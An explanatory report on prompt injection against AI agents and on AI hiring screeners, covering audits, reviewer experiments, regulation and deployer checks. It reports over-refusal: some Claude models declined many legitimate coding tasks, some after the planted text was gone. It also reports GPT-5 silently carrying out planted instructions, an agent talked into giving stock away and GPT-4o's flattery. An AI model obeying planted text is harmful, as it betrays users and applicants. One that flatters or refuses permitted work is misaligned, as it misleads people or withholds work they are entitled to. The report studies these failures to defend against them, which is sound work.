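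Test results are mixed on how well AI agents resist planted instructions. In a large public competition, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). But *INFUSE* (2026) found no consistent improvement in newer or more capable models. In its tests, GPT-5 was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-5-Nano and often carried out planted instructions as if they were part of the job. GPT-5 still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

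Resisting manipulation can also make a model less useful. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) tested five current models on 43 hidden texts that researchers found in public software projects. Four models never obeyed the texts, but Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave none in 16. Some of these refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused only once and often completed the task while pointing out the hidden text.

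The refusal rates come from coding tasks, so they may not apply to résumés or essays. If a screener refused that often, the employer would need people to read the applications it did not assess. Treating a refusal as a rejection would penalise honest applicants whose résumés triggered it by accident.

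## What the cases imply for AI decisions about people

An employer that finds hidden text in its applicants' résumés can buy a better filter. But the record since Tay also supports a broader argument, against letting AI systems make decisions about people on their own:

1. Users have repeatedly shifted deployed AI systems away from the behaviour their operators intended.
2. Systems that judge people are open to outsiders by the same routes.
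3. Such shifts can go unnoticed.
4. AI systems should therefore not decide alone whom to hire or what mark to give.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that human reviewers will correct some of the system's mistakes. If reviewers approve whatever the AI recommends, adding them changes little.

### What carries over from chatbots

Users have clearly changed what deployed systems do by adding text to their context. Journalists talked the shopkeeping agent Claudius into giving its stock away, and strangers on Twitter made a jobs bot threaten the president. There is much less evidence that outsiders have changed a commercial model's weights. Users' ratings probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but nobody intended that. Nobody has shown that Tay learned its views from trolls, or that planted pages changed a commercial model's values during pretraining. An employer therefore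 has more reason to worry that applicants will influence the verdict on their own applications than that they will gradually teach an AI screener new prejudices.

How exposed a screener is depends on its design.

| Route | Screener built on a language model | Screener that scores only fixed fields |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Open, through the underlying model's pretraining | Closed, unless the vendor trains on data from outsiders |
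| Ratings | Open to recruiters, if the vendor retrains on their decisions | The same |
| Live context | Open to every applicant | Closed; an applicant can only enter false values |
| Stored memory | Open if the system keeps notes between applications | Closed to planted text, though old results may count again |

A vendor can thus avoid most of the routes by freezing the weights, ignoring public ratings and accepting no free text. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines a system close to this. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in that role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and a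 score above 0.5 meant a recommendation. Applicants wrote nothing that the model read, so they could not plant instructions for it.

Even this design let some influences persist. If somebody applied to another pymetrics client within 330 days, pymetrics reused their old results, so one unlucky session could count against them at several employers. A model could also influence its successor if an employer hired people it recommended and later supplied them as examples for the new model. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* describes a similar loop, in which a hiring system retrained on its own output amplifies an existing bias. Bommasani and colleagues do not report that this happened at pymetrics.

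Freezing the weights would prevent the loop, but it wouldn't stop hidden text, which also works on a frozen model. Removing free text would stop hidden text, but the system would then ignore anything applicants can only explain in their own words.

Tay, a Twitter bot built to amuse young adults, is poor evidence about hiring software that a vendor has audited. Its case shows at most that a company can overlook an obvious way to misuse its product. The experiments on AI reviewers, graders and screeners are much more relevant, because planted text changed the scores and rankings. But those experiments mostly used general-purpose models with simple instructions, and nobody has published a similar test of a screener that an employer uses.

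### How a shift can escape notice

People noticed Tay's posts within hours and GPT-4o's flattery within days because so many of them could see the output. A rejected applicant sees one decision, often without reasons, and can't compare it with anyone else's. The employer sees more decisions but may look only at the people the system recommended.

An audit can miss a problem too, as happened with pymetrics. US regulators compare how often a selection process picks people from different groups:

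impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group

Recommending one group at less than 0.8 times the rate of another counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Researchers from pymetrics pooled all the company's applications and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

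US guidelines apply to each job separately, however, and the result changed when the researchers tested each position on its own. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 17.6% had adverse impact against Black applicants, even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model it built. The share was 10.6% after a correction for the number of tests. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact.

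Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains how pooling can hide the problem with the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs but not for finance jobs. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
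|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75, against white applicants |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60, against Black applicants |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Averages would hide a targeted manipulation just as well as they hid the disparities at pymetrics, which no attacker caused. A backdoor that favoured applicants who mentioned one university would barely change a screener's overall selection rates.

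A screener is still easier to inspect than a chatbot. Its output is a score or a short list, and a model like those at pymetrics always gives the same score for the same input. Bommasani and colleagues could therefore calculate how each of 3.4 million applicants would have fared at all 1,746 positions, including those they never applied for, which would be impossible with human interviews. Screeners built on language models are less predictable because chance can affect their answers, but an auditor can run the same application many times and take the average.

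### Comparison with human judges

People who assess others are also biased and easily influenced. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2004 experiment in which résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. The fact that an AI can be swayed is therefore a reason to prefer a human judge only if the AI is swayed more often than a person would be, or in a way that does more harm.

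One reason to expect more harm is that many employers use the same system. Human recruiters have different prejudices, so an applicant one recruiter dislikes may do well with the next. At pymetrics, 42 models each screened applicants for more than one company, and an applicant rejected by one of these models at one company would also fail at the others that used it.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If each application had independently faced the average 41.8% chance of rejection, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This calculation is crude because some jobs are much more selective than others, but the researchers' own analysis also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. They estimate that people would need to send 25 applications, not 10, to reduce the risk of rejection everywhere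 to below 0.1%.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. In that study, the number of applicants who failed everywhere was about what one would expect if each company had decided independently. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the earlier study used fictitious applicants. Real applicants differ more in suitability, and a weak one may fail repeatedly even when employers decide independently. But lack of ability can't be the whole explanation, since the researchers calculated that every applicant would have been recommended by at least one pymetrics model.

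The same uniformity could help someone manipulate a screener. A sentence that moves a résumé up one employer's list may work on every copy of the model, whereas an applicant has to charm each human interviewer separately. The applicant can also post the sentence online, much as authors seem to have shared hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Nobody has measured how well a planted sentence works across employers, who may give the same model different instructions.

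Faults in a shared screener are also easier to repair. A vendor that discovers the sentence can block it for all its clients at once, which is much faster than correcting a prejudice among thousands of recruiters. A shared screener is most dangerous when many employers depend on it and none of them checks it.

### Whether reviewers correct the AI or copy it

The usual remedy is to have a person make the final decision. Wilson and colleagues tested this by paying 528 people, recruited online, to screen résumés for 16 jobs. Half the jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

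In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). The fifth was clearly unqualified. A participant who avoided the fifth therefore had to choose either two white candidates and one of the others, or the reverse. The researchers measured how often participants chose two white candidates.

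Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the next three, they saw recommendations that were presented as an AI's but that the researchers had set in advance. Some were neutral. In the moderate condition, the recommendations favoured white candidates about as often as three real language models had in a separate test, or favoured the other group equally often. In the severe condition, the recommendations included every candidate from one group and none from the other.

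| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI favoured white candidates | High-status jobs: people chose a white majority | Low-status jobs: AI favoured white candidates | Low-status jobs: people chose a white majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, as in real models | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, reversed | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
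| Severe, matching stereotypes | 100% | 90.4% | 0% | 13.8% |
| Severe, reversed | 0% | 9.3% | 100% | 84.8% |

When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices showed almost exactly the same bias, whichever group it favoured. People resisted only when the bias was severe, and then only about 10–15% of the time. Rating the recommendations as poor did little to reduce their influence. For high-status jobs, participants who gave poor ratings were still 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates when the AI was severely biased against those candidates than when there was no AI advice.

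These results probably overstate how far a reviewer would follow bad advice about unequal candidates. The four qualified candidates were similar, so participants could use the AI's advice to break a tie without choosing anyone worse. They also had little at stake. They picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), although the AI never recommended him, so some were evidently not reading closely. The researchers excluded those rounds. Professional recruiters might take more care, but they also have more applications to get through, and previous hiring experience made no clear difference in this experiment.

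Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task seemed to help, raising the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. The study most similar to theirs had only 260 participants, who chose between German and Turkish candidates.

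The experiment tested racial bias, not planted text, but a reviewer who copies recommendations would pass on the effects of both. Planted text may be harder to notice, because a résumé with an invisible sentence looks like any other, while a reviewer might become suspicious if every recommended candidate were white.

Reviewers also can't correct a rejection they never see. On average, each pymetrics position attracted 2,404 applications, and the models rejected roughly 1,000 of them. Bommasani and colleagues consider it infeasible for people to read every application. At a minute each, the rejected applications alone would take about 17 hours. A random sample of 100 rejections would take less than two hours and would show whether the system was turning away good candidates.

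The argument therefore supports requiring reviewers to form their own view from the application, ideally before they see the AI's recommendation, rather than just sign each decision. Wilson and colleagues' participants showed no significant preference for either group when they had no recommendations. The study did not test whether people keep to their first judgement once the AI disagrees.

### What the law requires

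The European Union's AI Act treats many systems used in hiring, education and the courts as high-risk. Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces in full, covers several of the failures in the record:

- **Feedback loops.** If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence its later input, or reduce that risk as far as possible.
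- **Data poisoning.** Systems must include measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data.
- **Manipulated inputs.** The same duty applies to inputs designed to make a model err, which would seem to include hidden text in a résumé.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that feedback loops matter even without an attacker, because a model's outputs can change the data it later receives, so it ends up working on cases unlike those its developers tested. But the Act's rule on feedback loops doesn't apply to a screening system that stops learning once it is deployed. And because the Act uses phrases such as "where appropriate", companies and regulators have to decide how much protection is enough.

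Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that awareness alone won't achieve much, since even participants who distrusted the recommendations followed them.

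The EU has postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring and grading. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Colorado has moved from requiring precautions towards giving people rights after a decision. A law signed in May 2026 replaced an earlier act whose risk-management duties and impact assessments businesses had criticised (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*). By contrast, Wilson and Caliskan's *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (2025) had called for more impact assessments. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower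 Statute*, 2026).

Under Colorado's new law, a company that turns someone down with the help of an automated system must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* adds that the person can ask for the data the system used, correct factual errors and request "meaningful human review". The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026). Correction would help an applicant whose record listed the wrong degree, but not an honest applicant who lost an interview to someone who planted text, because the honest applicant's data would already be correct.

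The act's text, published by the Colorado General Assembly, also appears to exempt tools that only summarise information for a person, provided they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. But summaries aren't always neutral. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared summaries of résumés under names that suggested different demographic groups. In one pair, GPT-4o-mini linked one candidate's background to a job's "collaborative and innovative environment" and the other's to its "collaborative and communicative aspects". The researchers chose this pair because the difference was large, so it isn't typical, but a recruiter who read only the summaries could not have corrected for it.

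California's new law on automated decisions goes further in one respect, though it doesn't cover hiring. From 1 July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone must have a person corroborate the output using the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records. If that person can't do so, the employer may not use the output. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that a bill vetoed in 2025 would have applied to hiring as well. Checking the evidence is a better safeguard than approving a recommendation, but an employer could avoid the duty by claiming it did not rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

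American courts are also considering who is responsible when a vendor's software turns people down. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to sift applications, after what he said were 80 to 100 rejections. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could count as the employers' "agent" because they had plausibly delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to it. In May 2025, the court let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over nationwide, although Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this step a "low bar".

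In June 2026, the judge in the lawsuit against Workday allowed most of the remaining claims to proceed, including one that the software penalises gaps in employment, which may result from illness. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that this was not a ruling on whether Workday had discriminated. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Workday says that its tools don't make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that it tests its products rigorously. The plaintiffs can't check those tests because, Law360 reports, the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data. Nobody in the case alleges that applicants manipulated the software, but anyone who made that claim might have the same difficulty getting evidence.

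### What a deployer can check

An employer, school or journal that uses such a system can run some checks itself, without waiting for the law or relying on the vendor's assurances.

| Check | Failure it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | The system changes between one applicant and the next | Faults already in the fixed version |
| Repeat tests on paired cases | The verdict depends on a name, a phrase or planted text | Wordings and triggers nobody tested |
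| Logs of inputs | Hidden text influences a decision and nobody can tell afterwards | Influence that came through training |
| Rollback | A bad update continues to affect decisions after its discovery | Decisions the system has already made |
| Appeal to a person | The system misjudges an individual | People who don't appeal, and harm from other people's manipulation |

A frozen version has to include the instructions and surrounding software as well as the weights. In July 2025, xAI blamed Grok's worst posts on outdated instructions, not on the model. If a vendor changed the instructions halfway through an employer's hiring round, earlier and later applicants would be judged by different systems. Freezing the version until the round ends prevents this, though it may delay security improvements.

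In a paired test, the deployer makes two versions of the same application that differ in one respect and sees which the system prefers. Deployers can follow the method in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026). From 2,484 real résumés, the researchers kept 566 that had a suitable introductory paragraph and didn't mention AI. They had a language model rewrite only the introduction, so that the candidate expressed either trust in AI or caution about it. The qualifications stayed the same, and so did the professional tone, which could otherwise have affected the result.

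An employer could run the same test with planted praise. If the praise made no difference, the praised version would win about half the time, usually between 228 and 272 of 500 independent comparisons without ties. If it won 300, the employer would have good reason to think the praise had worked. The employer should repeat the test after every update, and separately for each kind of job, because opposite effects could cancel out in a pooled result.

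Deployers should log the exact text the model received, because a copy of the résumé as it appears on the page would miss white text on a white background. They should also log the version of the system. An investigator can then delete a suspicious sentence, run the application through the same version again and see whether the verdict changes. The logs contain a lot of personal information, so the deployer also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

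Rolling back to an earlier version limits the damage once somebody has found a fault, provided that version still exists. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o stopped the flattery, but rolling back a hiring screener does not undo the rejections the faulty version has already made. The deployer has to use its logs to find those applications and assess them again, preferably before it fills the job.

An appeal can correct mistakes that no general test would reveal. Jill Hughes, one of the plaintiffs who joined Mobley, says she received some rejections stating that she lacked a minimum qualification she actually had. A reviewer could settle that in minutes by comparing her résumé with the job advertisement. But someone who lost a place to a manipulated application would gain little from a review of their own file, because the fault is in another applicant's file. To find it, the reviewer would also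 have to check the successful applications.
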